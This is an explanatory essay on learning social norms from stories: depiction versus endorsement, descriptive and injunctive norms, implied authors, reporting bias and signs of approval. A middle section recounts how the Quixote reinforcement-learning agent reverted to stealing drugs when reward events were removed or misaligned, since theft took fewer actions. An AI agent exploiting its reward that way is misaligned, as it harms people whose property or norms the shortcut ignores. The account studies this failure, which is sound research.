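# Learning Social Norms from Stories: Telling What Is Depicted from What Is Endorsed

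## What is the difference between depicting conduct and endorsing it?

Social norms are a group's informal rules about what conduct is acceptable. People learn them from instruction, from watching one another, from praise and rebuke, and from stories. Parents read fables to children partly to teach norms, and some computer scientists have proposed teaching machines in the same way. But stories are full of theft, lies and cruelty. A novel about a murderer is not usually an endorsement of murder, and most adult readers can tell, though many would struggle to explain how.

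To depict an act is to show it happening in a story, whatever attitude the story takes to it. To endorse an act is to invite the audience to approve of it, and the opposite of endorsing is condemning. Take the following tale, which a grown man tells about his childhood:

> My sister Ilse worked for a baker who owned twelve silver spoons. The winter I had the fever, she took one and sold it to buy medicine. "He only has one mouth," she told me. The baker blamed the kitchen boy and turned him out into the snow. I was well by spring. I have never known a better woman than Ilse.

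A reader could take any of these claims from it:

- People steal.
- Ilse approves of her theft.
- Her brother, who tells the story, approves of it.
- The work approves of it.
- The society approves of it.
- Stealing a spoon to buy medicine is right.

The tale supports some of these claims much better than others, and any of them could be true even if the others are false. It contains one theft in an invented town, which is poor evidence about how often anyone steals. Ilse's joke about the baker's mouth sounds like approval, but people also joke about things that trouble their conscience. Her brother praises her as a woman but does not quite praise the theft, and he is not a neutral judge because he owes her his life.

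A writer who wanted plain approval for Ilse could have left out the kitchen boy, and for some readers at least, the snow spoils the brother's last sentence. The baker throws a servant out for stealing and nobody in the tale objects, which suggests that the town condemns theft even while the narrator admires a thief. The town is invented, though, and the people who tell the tale and listen to it may have other norms. Even if everyone in the town approved of Ilse, someone could still argue that she did wrong, because a norm can exist without being a good one.

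### What people do and what people approve of

Psychologists have a standard pair of terms for the gap between "people steal" and "people approve of stealing". Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished descriptive norms, meaning what most people do, from injunctive norms, meaning what most people approve or disapprove of. People confuse the two easily, since groups often do what they approve of. But the two motivate differently. A descriptive norm works as a hint that an action is probably sensible, while an injunctive norm works through the prospect of other people's reactions. (The bare word "norm" means an injunctive norm from here on.)

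One of their experiments set the two kinds of norm against each other in the parking garage of a hospital. The experimenters covered the floor with litter. For some visitors they left it scattered, and for others they swept it into three large piles. As each visitor came out of the elevator, an actor either walked past or dropped a handbill on the floor in plain view, which was meant to draw the visitor's attention to the state of the place. Visitors then found a handbill under the windshield wiper of their own car, with no bin nearby, and a hidden observer noted who threw it on the ground. The results for the 127 visitors were:

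| State of the floor | Littered after the actor walked past | Littered after the actor dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Litter scattered | 33% | 45% |
| Litter swept into piles | 29% | 18% |

So the same prompt increased littering on the scattered floor and reduced it on the swept one. With about thirty people in each condition, neither change is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them is. Cialdini and colleagues noted another possible explanation. A man who litters beside neat piles looks especially obnoxious, and visitors may simply have wanted to be unlike him. They therefore ran another experiment, without a litterer, at a public library. There, 10% of drivers littered when given a handbill that asked them not to, compared with 25% when the handbill was about visiting the art museum. The experimenters could not check what visitors were thinking about in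 either place.

The two garage floors held the same litter, so they were equivalent as records of what people do there. The difference was that someone had swept the litter on one of them, which suggested disapproval. For someone trying to learn norms from stories, depicted thefts are like the litter, and a punishment, a narrator's comment or a character's shame is like the sweeping. Any such feature is a "sign of approval" in the sense that it is evidence of the story's attitude, whether approving or disapproving.

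A single depicted crime in an otherwise honest setting may not strengthen the norm against it. Cialdini and colleagues found a similar effect with littering in a college dormitory, where one watermelon rind on a clean floor cut littering from 10.7% to 3.6%, apparently because it made people notice how clean everything else was. A 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, described in FORRT's teaching chapter *Social Norms*, makes that result less certain. The clean or dirty state of a place again affected littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to drop more.

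The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more demanding account of what a norm is in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014). In her account, a social norm depends on two expectations. People have an empirical expectation when they believe that enough of the relevant group follows the rule. They have a normative expectation when they believe that enough of the group thinks one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. A rule is a social norm if people prefer to follow it on condition that they hold both expectations. A convention, such as bowing rather than shaking hands, needs only the empirical expectation.

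On Bicchieri's account, moral norms are rules that people keep regardless of what others do. The test is whether "everyone else does it" is an acceptable excuse for breaking the rule. It is acceptable from someone who hasn't paid his dues, but not from a soldier who has killed prisoners. The rule against theft could plausibly pass or fail this test, depending on the town and what is stolen.

A normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, so it may not match what anyone privately thinks. Bicchieri describes groups that maintain a norm most members dislike. Each member sees the others complying, assumes they sincerely support the norm, and says nothing. Asking people what they personally favour would not reveal such a norm.

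An observer who only watches what people do can also miss a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. Starving Ik hunters went out alone so that nobody could oblige them to share a catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though the hunters were hiding because of that norm. Ilse's tale is a weaker example. She apparently never owns up, even after the boy loses his place, most likely because she knows what the town would think of her.

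### Character, narrator and implied author

Literary theory distinguishes the characters in a story and the narrator who tells it from the implied author, a term the critic Wayne Booth introduced in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). The implied author is the outlook that a reader, going by the work itself, attributes to its maker. Booth wanted the concept partly to explain unreliable narrators, whose values differ from those of the work they narrate. To say that a narrator's values are flawed, a critic needs another set of values to compare them with.

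*Implied Author* (2013), an entry in the *Living Handbook of Narratology*, lists several kinds of evidence about the implied author: the invention of the characters and events, the choice of a narrator, the order of episodes and the wording. The implied author never speaks directly, but everything in the text, including everything the narrator says, counts as evidence about it. In Ilse's tale, the brother chose to praise his sister, but the implied author chose a brother who would praise her and give the boy in the snow only one sentence.

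The implied author is also distinct from the living writer. According to the same entry, the late Tolstoy was much less sure of many of his ideas than his books suggest, and Dostoevsky's last novels show great understanding of ideologies that he fiercely attacked as a journalist. A writer's own opinions therefore don't settle what a book endorses. A book can also have more than one attitude. According to the entry, *The Brothers Karamazov* has two implied authors, one who builds a defence of God and another who undermines it.

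A story's stance is its attitude to an act it depicts, which can be endorsing, condemning, mixed or absent. Readers attribute this stance to the implied author, a concept some theorists would drop altogether. *Implied Author* collects objections to the concept, and the most relevant here is that neither Booth nor his successors showed how to identify the implied author of a given text. Yacobi explains in *Narrative and Normative Pattern* that this is hard because readers can never simply trust the narrator, yet the author's values reach them only through the narrator. Two careful readers can infer different implied authors. The text limits what they can reasonably claim, but they still have to infer the stance.

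### The norm learner's problem

A norm learner is any person or program that infers a group's norms from evidence. When the evidence is stories, the learner starts with a record of who did what, to whom and in what circumstances. From this it tries to infer injunctive norms, which are whether the group approves of, disapproves of or doesn't mind each kind of act in each kind of circumstance. To get from the depicted acts to the norms, the learner needs to know the stance taken toward each act, which stories mostly leave unstated.

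Suppose two towns tell the tale of Ilse with exactly the same events, but parents in one town tell it as a model of devotion and parents in the other tell it as a warning about who suffers for a theft. A procedure that takes only the depicted acts as input will return the same answer for both towns, and because their norms are opposite, it will be wrong about at least one of them. Adding the punishments to the input only partly helps, because each punishment is another depicted act that the tellers may or may not endorse. The baker, for example, punishes the wrong person for a theft, so a learner who takes his conduct to express the community's norms has to decide whether the community endorses that mistake too.

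It is easier to represent the difference between common and approved conduct than to learn it from stories. The program in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) stores how often people do a thing separately from whether they may do it, so it can record that cheating is both frequent and impermissible. But it learns from plain statements such as "you should not eat on the bus" or "people never eat on the bus", where the wording shows which sort of claim the speaker is making. The wording of a story seldom shows this. Even in real life, seeing an event may not be enough to tell which norm applies. Olson and Forbus imagine a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another customer throw peanut shells on the floor, looks around for a reaction and sees none. The child still can't tell whether throwing shells is optional there or required.

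The early case for using stories faced this problem. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, suggested that a machine could treat characters' actions as demonstrations of behaviour that suits their culture. By that rule, Ilse demonstrates that one should steal for a sick brother. The same paper points out that people often tell a story because something unexpected happened, so a listener may infer that the opposite is normal. The tale would then show that bakers' apprentices don't usually steal. Each inference is reasonable for some stories, but the first yields an injunctive norm and the second a descriptive one, and a learner that doesn't know the stance has no principled way to choose between them. Riedl noted that stories rarely make their values explicit, and he expected a computer to need something like human-level comprehension to extract them.

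### How programs learn

Some programs that researchers have tried to teach with stories use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The score has to include everything the designers want. If they reward the program for acting like story characters, it learns to act like them even when they steal.

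A language model is a program trained to predict what comes next in a text. By doing this repeatedly, it can write, answer questions and, when developers connect it to other software, take actions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, developers adjust the model so that it better predicts a vast collection of documents. Only the accuracy of the predictions matters at this stage, so predicting Ilse's excuse counts as much as predicting a sermon against theft.

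Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as examples of helpful answers. A pretrained model can produce many kinds of text, and developers use fine-tuning to steer which kinds it usually produces. They choose the texts, but they don't fully control what the model learns from them. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred tales like the brother's would get better at writing such tales, and it might also pick up his admiration for Ilse, the author's doubts about that admiration, or just a tendency to take spoons.

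## What does a learner acquire if it copies what characters usually do?

The simplest way to learn conduct from stories is to collect many stories about one kind of situation and do what the characters in them usually do. Quixote, a system built in 2016 by Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, works roughly like this. It is old by the standards of the field and far simpler than a current language model, but anyone can trace how a sentence in a story becomes a number in its training. This makes it easier to see what copying characters does and doesn't teach.

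Quixote uses reinforcement learning to train an agent, a program that acts in a simulated world. Normally a programmer has to write the rule that scores the agent's actions. Harrison and Riedl wanted to let people who can't program create that rule by telling stories.

### How Quixote turns stories into scores

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, combine stories about the same task into a plot graph, a compact record of the ways the task can go. The graph contains events and two kinds of relation between them. An order relation means that one event has to happen before another, though other events can come between them. A mutual exclusion means that two events never happen in the same story. In a plot graph for a trip to the pharmacy, a customer has to leave the house before buying anything, and can't both get and fail to get a prescription from the same examination.

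When the stories come from ordinary people, software has to find the events first. It groups sentences with similar meanings, treats each group as one event, and discards sentences that fit no group. Then it compares the events in pairs to see which come first and which never occur together. This process removes mistakes and stray details, and would probably also remove a remark like "I have never known a better woman than Ilse", since other people telling the same story would have no reason to include it.

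Quixote then unfolds the plot graph into a trajectory tree. The root is the beginning of the task, each branch is something that could happen next, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete story. The agent tracks its place in the tree, which records the events that have already happened. Without that record, an agent that earned points for entering a building could keep entering and leaving indefinitely to earn more.

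Finally, Quixote gives the agent a reward whenever it does something that moves it to a new event in the tree. The size of the reward depends on how many of the stories contain that event:

reward for an event = 10 × (number of stories containing it ÷ number of stories)

An event that occurs in every story earns 10 points, and one that occurs in half of them earns 5. The idea is that storytellers mention an event more often if the outcome depends on it. The agent loses 1 point for anything that doesn't advance the plot, which encourages it to be quick. Harrison and Riedl chose 10 because it worked in their test, and they expected other settings to need a different number.

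The agent trains over many episodes, or runs through the task, and acts mostly at random in the early ones. The stories don't have to describe every movement, because the agent can work out how to walk from one event to the next.

### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl tried the method in Pharmacy World, a simulated grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent must bring drugs home, preferably strong ones. To buy strong drugs, it needs money from the bank and a prescription from the doctor or the clinic, and each medical examination has a one in four chance of failing. It can buy weak drugs without a prescription. It can also steal what it needs. An agent rewarded only for getting the strong drugs would tend to steal them, because that takes the fewest actions.

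For this test the researchers built the plot graph by hand instead of collecting stories. It included events such as withdrawing money, getting a prescription and buying the drugs, but no theft. The graph generated 213 stories and a tree of 827 nodes, or points that a story can reach. The researchers also matched the events to the agent's actions by hand.

After 200,000 episodes, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the examination at the clinic failed, it tried the doctor after visiting the bank, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drugs.

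*Learning from Stories*, a longer paper by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, reports how people judged this conduct. The researchers showed 83 participants pairs of replays and asked which agent behaved in a more humanlike way. Participants chose Quixote's agent in 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent that was rewarded only for getting home with drugs. In 91 comparisons with an agent that copied human players' choices, they chose Quixote's agent 14 times and the other agent 42 times, and called the two equal 35 times. The human players had kept trying for a prescription before doing anything else, while Quixote's agent stopped at the bank on the way to its second examination. These results don't measure approval, because the question was about humanlike behavior, which can include stealing.

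The same paper includes a better test of what the agent had learned. Harrison and colleagues removed single events from the tree, to imitate software that fails to match a story sentence to any available action. Most removals did no harm, but removing "Withdraw Money", "Buy Strong Drugs" or "Buy Weak Drugs" made the agent go back to stealing.

Without a reward for buying the drugs, the agent loses fewer points at the counter by stealing them. Buying takes two actions, asking for the drugs and paying for them, and loses 2 points, while stealing takes one action and loses 1. Stealing never had a penalty of its own. It lost the agent the same number of points as any other action that didn't advance the plot, such as a step in the wrong direction. The agent had avoided stealing only because buying earned more reward.

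A badly matched word could have the same effect. When software paired events with actions by comparing their wording, it matched "Buy Strong Drugs" to both "Purchase" and "Pick Up". Picking up drugs without asking for them, which is theft, then earned the reward for buying and took one less step. The agent learned to steal unless the reward for a proper purchase was large enough to outweigh the extra step.

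Riedl described the result similarly. According to a forum post about the project, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, he said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories. The difference matters whenever the stories leave something out. If they never mention paying, a customer who knows that people condemn theft still has a reason to pay, but Quixote's agent doesn't.

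### Robbery World

If the agent avoids theft only because its stories contain none, then stories about theft should teach it to steal. Harrison and Riedl (2016) effectively tested this in *Learning From Stories* with a bank robbery scenario, although their aim was to create convincing characters for games and simulations.

The stories came from an earlier project that paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe how they thought a bank robbery would happen. The 60 stories were about a robber called John and a teller called Sally, and were written in simple sentences with one verb each. In one story, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money, and she hands it over. After he leaves, she calls the police, who catch him, and the story ends with his conviction.

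Robbery World contains John, Sally and the police, and allows 97 different actions, including drawing a gun, shooting someone and pressing the alarm. One learned plan chooses the actions of all the characters. An episode ends when John gets away with the money, is arrested or dies. The scoring follows the same principle as in Pharmacy World. Any action that advances the plot receives a base reward of 2, and any other action receives a penalty of 1. But here Quixote weights each reward by how closely the wording of the action resembles the event in the stories, rather than by the share of stories that contain the event. Training lasted 500,000 episodes.

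Harrison and Riedl first tried two simple reward rules that used no stories. When they rewarded any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When they rewarded John for leaving with the money, he walked in, took the money from the cash register and left without dealing with anyone. The researchers counted both results as failures, even though the first prevented the robbery, because they wanted the characters' actions to correspond to one of the plots in the training stories. In every one of those stories, John has some contact with Sally or the police.

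With the stories, and with events matched to actions by hand, the characters carried out the robbery as the workers had told it. The researchers then let software do the matching, using three thresholds for how similar an event and an action had to be. Cleaning the 60 stories had produced about 350,000 possible plots, most of them the same events in slightly different orders. Removing the events that matched no action left far fewer:

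| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | What the characters learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery in which the police play no part |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same robbery as with hand matching |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | A robbery in which John showing Sally the gun counts as many different events |

All three results met the criterion, including the last, which the researchers thought most people would find unnatural. No action in Robbery World really corresponds to an event like "John sees Sally", but at the loosest threshold the software could still find a match for it.

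The result at 0.8 is more revealing about norm learning. The software found no match between the actions of the police and the events that involved them, so the police dropped out of the training plots, and the robbery went ahead without them. Harrison and Riedl reported this result as consistent, and it did match the training plots, which no longer included police. A reader would say that the story had lost its punishment, and punishment can be a sign that the storyteller condemns the crime. Quixote cannot detect that loss. Even when the police are present, an arrest that advances the plot earns the same base reward as a threat with a gun.

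The method reproduces what its stories depict. The agent in Pharmacy World is honest because Harrison and Riedl wrote a plot graph without theft, and John robs the bank because 60 people described a robbery. Nothing in the plot graph, the tree or the rewards represents approval, so approval can affect what the agent learns only through someone's choice of stories. Given a few dozen versions of Ilse's tale, Quixote would reward stealing the spoon, selling it and dismissing the kitchen boy, whether or not its tellers admired Ilse.

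### Riedl's case for learning from stories

In Science Friday's American radio interview *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), the presenter suggested that Riedl was putting his own moral values into the robot. Riedl replied that the values would be those of whoever told it the stories. His larger ambition was to give a computer all of a society's popular fiction and have it work out the society's values.

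Riedl argued for using stories partly because the alternatives are worse. Nobody has managed to write down everything a machine would need to know about acceptable conduct. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), which announced the project, says there is no "user manual" for being human. Stories already exist in huge numbers, and most people can tell one without training. Riedl also pointed out that a story can state a character's thoughts, which someone watching a real person can't observe.

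Riedl said on Science Friday that storytellers can hardly avoid putting the values they cherish into their protagonists. Antagonists, he said, act against those values and tend to get what they deserve, so a machine should in theory learn that certain behaviour leads to bad outcomes. When the presenter objected that television is full of shooting, Riedl answered that machine learning picks up the most common patterns in its material, and that antiheroes are a small minority of everything a society has produced. He added that people who tell a computer a very simple story, such as one about a visit to the bank, tend to describe what should happen, with characters who stand in line and don't steal.

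This last observation is plausible for visits to the bank, but it depends on what the researchers ask for. The workers behind Robbery World also described a standard procedure, in their case for armed robbery. It seems that people asked for a typical story describe how such an event normally goes, and their description matches approved conduct when the event itself is respectable.

The claim about protagonists could well be true of most popular fiction, but a learner can use it only if it can tell which character the storyteller admires. Georgia Tech's announcement described Quixote as earning rewards for acting like the protagonist and not like the antagonist, but the published versions make no such distinction. They reward whatever advances the plot, and the main character of the robbery stories is the robber. To identify the admired character, a learner has to infer the story's stance,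 which is the original problem. *Learning Norms from Stories (2019)* avoided it by using Goofus and Gallant, a children's comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other well. In 2016, Riedl called Quixote a "primitive first step" towards general moral reasoning and didn't claim to have solved the problem.

He also claims that the values a society cherishes will be the most common pattern in its stories. That depends on whether stories are a fair sample of how people behave, and there are good reasons to think they aren't.

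### Why common events are rare in stories

People mostly tell stories about events worth telling. Someone who sees a man grab a box of pills and run may tell the story for years, but is unlikely to mention buying cough medicine without incident. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people mention them. The paper, which is about programs that gather general knowledge from text, questions the common assumption that people write about actions about as often as the actions happen. One of its hypotheses, as listed in Rudinger's (2017) lecture slides, is that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to convey it.

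An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that a town's pharmacy has 1,000 visits in a year, and 5 of them are thefts. People retell 80% of the thefts but only 0.2% of the ordinary visits:

- Thefts: 5 × 0.8 = 4 stories.
- Ordinary visits: 995 × 0.002 = 1.99, or about 2 stories.

About four of the six stories depict a theft. A learner that treated the stories as a representative sample would conclude that two thirds of people who enter a pharmacy intend to steal, when the true figure is one in 200.

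The same calculation works for any event if it is written in terms of odds:

odds of theft in stories = odds of theft in life × (chance of retelling a theft ÷ chance of retelling an ordinary visit)

In the example, the odds of theft in real life are 1 to 199. A theft is 400 times as likely to be retold as an ordinary visit, so the odds in stories are about 2 to 1. Collecting more stories doesn't help. A million visits would produce about 4,000 stories of theft and 1,990 of ordinary shopping, and the learner would be more confident of the same wrong answer. It could correct its estimate if it knew how often people retell each kind of event, but the stories don't include that information.

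The rule Quixote used in Pharmacy World would, with these six stories, give the theft a reward of about 6.7 points and the purchase about 3.3. The agent wouldn't necessarily steal, because the honest route might include other events that earn points, such as going to the bank. But the weighting would favour the theft only because people like to talk about it.

Riedl recognised this problem, saying that all stories interesting enough to tell are in some sense outliers. News reports about a bank robbery, for instance, describe what made it different from others, so a machine that read many of them might never learn what most robberies have in common. He proposed paying people to write typical stories, or using children's books about ordinary occasions, such as a visit to the doctor or the first day of school. Either should reduce the bias towards unusual events, but typical stories can still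 depict misconduct. The robbery stories came from workers paid to describe a typical robbery, and the characters trained on them still robbed the bank.

Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that an earlier generation of language models could generalise well enough to judge the plausibility of common things that people rarely mention. But the models also overestimated very rare actions and outcomes, which made the bias in their training texts worse. The study tested older models on plausibility, so it doesn't show what current models learn about conduct from the fiction in their training data.

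### What a surprise tells the reader

A reader of the six pharmacy stories would probably infer that customers usually pay, not that most of them steal, because the stories present the theft as remarkable. This is Riedl's inference from the unexpected to the normal. He cited Gordon and Schubert (2011), who tried in *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* to extract "if–then" rules from ordinary sentences, including rules about what usually results from an action.

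In the sentence "He picked up the medicine but left without paying," the word "but" suggests that the second half goes against what the writer expects, so a program could extract the rule that someone who picks up medicine will usually pay for it. It could learn this from a single story about a thief, without any stories about honest customers. Quixote doesn't do this, and a version that did would represent what happens in pharmacies much more accurately.

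The rule is still only a descriptive norm, and surprise doesn't make it an injunctive one, because good conduct can be surprising too. Applied to "She couldn't afford the medicine, but a stranger paid for it," the same reasoning gives the rule that strangers don't usually pay for other people's medicine. That rule is true, but a program that assumed people approve of the opposite of every surprising act would classify the stranger's act as wrong.

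The inference also fails where bad conduct is common. Suppose all but one of the milkmen in a town water the milk, everyone resents it, and people tell a story about the one who doesn't. A program could correctly infer from the townspeople's surprise at him that milkmen there usually water the milk. If it then assumed that people approve of the usual practice, it would learn the opposite of what the townspeople think.

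Gordon and Schubert used patterns in text to estimate how often people do ordinary things, such as eating a sandwich, going to sleep, getting married and writing a book. Even perfect estimates wouldn't show which activities people approve of. Rarity is some evidence of disapproval, because condemnation is part of why people don't steal more often. But writing a book is also rare, and hardly anyone disapproves of it.

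## How does a story show what it approves of?

If counting events doesn't reveal what people approve of, a learner has to look at how each story presents those events. Experienced readers do this constantly, using many different signs of approval. Seven of these signs are especially common, and all of them can mislead.

### Seven signs and how they fail

The most direct sign is a stated moral. If Ilse's brother had ended his tale with "So never count the cost when your family needs you", listeners would know how he wanted them to take it. But a moral may not fit its story. Daniel Defoe promises in his preface to *Moll Flanders* (1722) that every wicked act in the book turns out badly, yet Moll steals for years and ends up repentant and comfortably off, partly on the money from her thefts. An author who expects trouble from censors has a reason to add a moral whether or not it fits the story.

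A narrator can also judge an act by calling a theft "shameful" or the thief "poor Ilse". This shows what the narrator thinks, but the author may disagree, since some narrators are foolish or dishonest. In Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), the speaker calmly recommends that poor Irish parents sell their babies as food. He approves of the scheme throughout, but Swift was attacking how the rich treated the Irish poor.

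A character's fate can also show whether a story approves of what the character did. In the Grimms' *Snow White*, the wicked queen is made to dance in red-hot shoes until she dies, and few listeners think the tale approves of her. But in tragedies and the lives of martyrs, people suffer for doing right. Sophocles' Antigone dies for burying her brother, and a learner that treated every death as a sign of disapproval would wrongly conclude that the play condemns the burial.

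Storytellers often use other characters' reactions to show listeners how to respond. If Ilse's neighbours had stopped greeting her, listeners would probably take it as a judgment on her. But it also matters who is reacting. In Hans Christian Andersen's *The Emperor's New Clothes*, a whole city praises clothes that don't exist, and Andersen sides with the one child who says the emperor is wearing nothing. A learner that went by the majority would wrongly conclude that the story endorses the praise.

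A character's shame or pride about their own actions can also suggest what a story approves of. A thief who can't sleep afterwards suggests that the story treats the theft as wrong. But people feel guilty about whatever they have learned to think is wrong. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels wicked for helping a man escape from slavery, although the novel presents his help as admirable.

Audiences also tend to sympathise with the character whose viewpoint they share. People watching a film about a robbery often hope that the guard won't turn round, because they have spent an hour with the robbers. Close access to a character's thoughts can make even serious crimes easier to accept, but it can also have the opposite effect. Edgar Allan Poe's *The Tell-Tale Heart* is told entirely by the murderer, and the more he insists that he is sane, the less convincing he becomes.

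Genre affects how readers interpret all the other signs. A beating in a puppet show is usually a joke, and a talking fox in a fable is probably there to teach something. But writers also borrow genres for other purposes. Hilaire Belloc's *Cautionary Tales for Children* (1907) parodies moral verse for children. In one poem, a boy lets go of his nurse's hand and is eaten by a lion. A reader who missed the parody would think Belloc was seriously teaching children to hold hands.

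Several signs that agree are better evidence that a story approves of something than any one sign alone. Deciding how much weight each sign deserves and building a program that can detect them are further problems.

### Why people tell the story

People also signal their attitudes when they talk about their own lives. In *Narrative Analysis*, the linguists William Labov and Joshua Waletzky (1967) argued that researchers should start with the most basic narrative structures in order to understand complex narratives. They expected to find these basic structures in people's spoken accounts of personal experience, which they analysed clause by clause (Johnstone, 2016).

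Some clauses in a story report what happened, in order. Others carry what Labov and Waletzky called evaluation, which shows why the events matter to the teller. Labov developed the idea in *The Transformation of Experience in Narrative Syntax* (1972). A story without evaluation leaves the listener asking "So what?"

One way a storyteller can show approval is to interrupt the story and state its point, which Labov called external evaluation. A man describing how his sister Ilse saved his life might stop to say, "I have never known a better woman than Ilse." Another way is to embed the evaluation in the story by quoting what somebody said at the time. If he quoted a neighbour telling Ilse that any sister would have done the same, listeners would hear the point from a witness instead of from him.

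Labov also found evaluation in references to things that didn't happen. A teller who says "She never asked the baker for the money" is comparing what Ilse did with something she might have done. This is a useful clue for a norm learner, because people seldom mention that someone didn't do something unless they or their listeners might have expected it.

But a teller can evaluate an event without approving of it. Labov collected many of his stories by asking people whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed, and the point of an answer may just be how close the teller came to dying. A teller who says "I thought I was finished" is explaining why a knife fight is worth describing, not whether he should have been in it. Someone listening to a personal story can ask the teller what he meant, but a reader of a novel usually can't ask anyone, and the person evaluating the events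 may be fictional too.

### The response that a work calls for

These signs are evidence of a story's stance, and the philosopher Berys Gaut gives an account of what it means for a work to have one in *The Ethical Criticism of Art* (1998). In his view, a work shows its attitude through the responses it prescribes, or calls for, towards what it represents. If two novels described the same torture in equal detail, but one called for horror and the other for delight, only the second would endorse the torture.

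The response a story calls for can differ from what readers actually feel. A thriller calls for suspense even if it bores every reader, and someone who enjoys the torture in the first novel has misread it. Gaut used this account to argue that ethics affects the value of art. If a joke calls for amusement at something that doesn't deserve it, the audience has a reason not to be amused, and Gaut counts this as an artistic flaw in the work.

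The account separates the act in the story from the response to it, so a norm learner has something definite to look for. But a critic still has to infer that response from the same unreliable signs.

### When readers refuse to agree

Novelists can make almost any event true in a story by stating it. *Imaginative Resistance Without Conflict* gives the example of a novel which states that packs of wolves were roaming the towns of England by 2010. Readers accept this even though they know it is false in real life. Kendall Walton's *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994) uses a different kind of sentence, which states that Giselda did the right thing when she killed her baby, because the baby was a girl. Most readers will accept that Giselda killed her baby, and even that her whole village approved, but not that she was right.

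Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* (2021) quotes an example by Richard Moran, who imagines two changes to *Macbeth*. In the first, the play states that Macbeth didn't order Duncan's murder, and the audience would accept this. In the second, the murder happens as before, but the play presents it as unfortunate only because it interfered with Macbeth's sleep. Moran thinks the second change would be an entirely different kind of task for the imagination.

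According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler called readers' response to such a claim a "doubling of the narrator". Readers stop treating the narrator's word as the truth about the story's world and hear it as one person's opinion, as if they wanted to reply "That's what you think". For a norm learner, the sentence about Giselda is therefore evidence about the narrator, and it doesn't establish that killing the baby was right, even within the story.

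Philosophers disagree about why readers resist. Walton suggested that whether an act is right depends on other facts about it, and that readers won't let a story change which facts make an act right. Connolly ties accepting a moral claim, even in make-believe, to the feelings of the person judging. This could explain why someone who feels only horror at the killing can't accept that Giselda was right.

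Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argued that readers are mainly unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine such things. She thought imagining something requires more participation than merely supposing it for the sake of argument. Readers often export claims from fiction, meaning they apply something from a story to the real world. A reader of *Moby-Dick* might learn how whalers stripped the blubber from a carcass, for example, without concluding that Captain Ahab existed. On Gendler's account, people resist when a story seems to invite them to export a moral outlook they don't want. Accepting that Giselda was right would feel like conceding something about baby girls in general.

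If this is correct, a moral claim made without argument can be quite good evidence about the storyteller's intended audience. A storyteller who says that Giselda was right and moves on presumably expects listeners not to object. If they expected an objection, they would probably argue the point or give the line to a character.

Resistance also depends on what the reader already believes. A listener who shared Giselda's norm would feel no resistance, and a program with no moral views of its own might accept the norm as easily as it accepts the wolves. A learner with firm views risks resisting too much. Rosenbaum points out that a reader who stays engaged with a story may learn norms she had previously denied. Someone who stopped reading at every unfamiliar moral claim would learn very little about what other societies approve of. The learner can avoid both errors by recording that the storyteller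 approves of an act without coming to approve of it too.

### Characters whom audiences like too much

A story can make a wrongdoer attractive without presenting his actions as right. Eaton (2012), in *Robust Immoralism*, begins with her affection for Tony Soprano, the gangster protagonist of the television series *The Sopranos*. She lists murder, theft and extortion among his many wrongs, but still misses him like an old friend. Eaton calls such characters rough heroes. Veldran (2022), in *Pulling for Moralism*, describes a rough hero as someone the audience morally disapproves of but also sympathises with, likes or admires. Grillo, in *The Success of the Rough Hero, or Evil as an Aesthetic-Cognitive Principle*, traces the term to David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

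Rough heroes are a hard case because the signs of approval and disapproval conflict even when the audience reads each one correctly. *The Sopranos* is told mostly from Tony's point of view, and he is charming and has a family to worry about. The series also shows what he does to people and doesn't excuse it. A learner that treated affection for Tony as approval of his actions would conclude that the series endorses murder. If it considered only his victims, it would conclude that the series simply condemns him, and it couldn't explain why Eaton misses him.

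Eaton argues that some of these works are morally flawed to the extent that they endorse an immoral character, and that this flaw can make them better as art. *In Defense of Immoralism* (Herbert, 2024) defends her view. Herbert accepts that the moral flaw may contribute to artistic merit only indirectly, but argues that this is enough if the connection between them is necessary. Paris (2019), in *The "Moralism" in Immoralism*, finds some of Eaton's claims poorly supported and thinks her argument relies on hidden moralist assumptions, which conflict with her position.

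Someone could also deny that these works are morally flawed. Liking a murderer may be troubling, but it doesn't prove that the series endorses him. A writer might encourage viewers to like Tony so that they notice how easily charm affects their judgment. Veldran thinks that immoral characters can improve people's moral intuitions.

Liking a person doesn't have to mean endorsing his conduct, and for norm learning that distinction matters more than whether the flaw improves the art. A learner should therefore record a story's stance towards a character separately from its stance towards each of the character's actions. Ilse's brother praises her without quite praising the theft, and a single score for "Ilse" would lose that difference.

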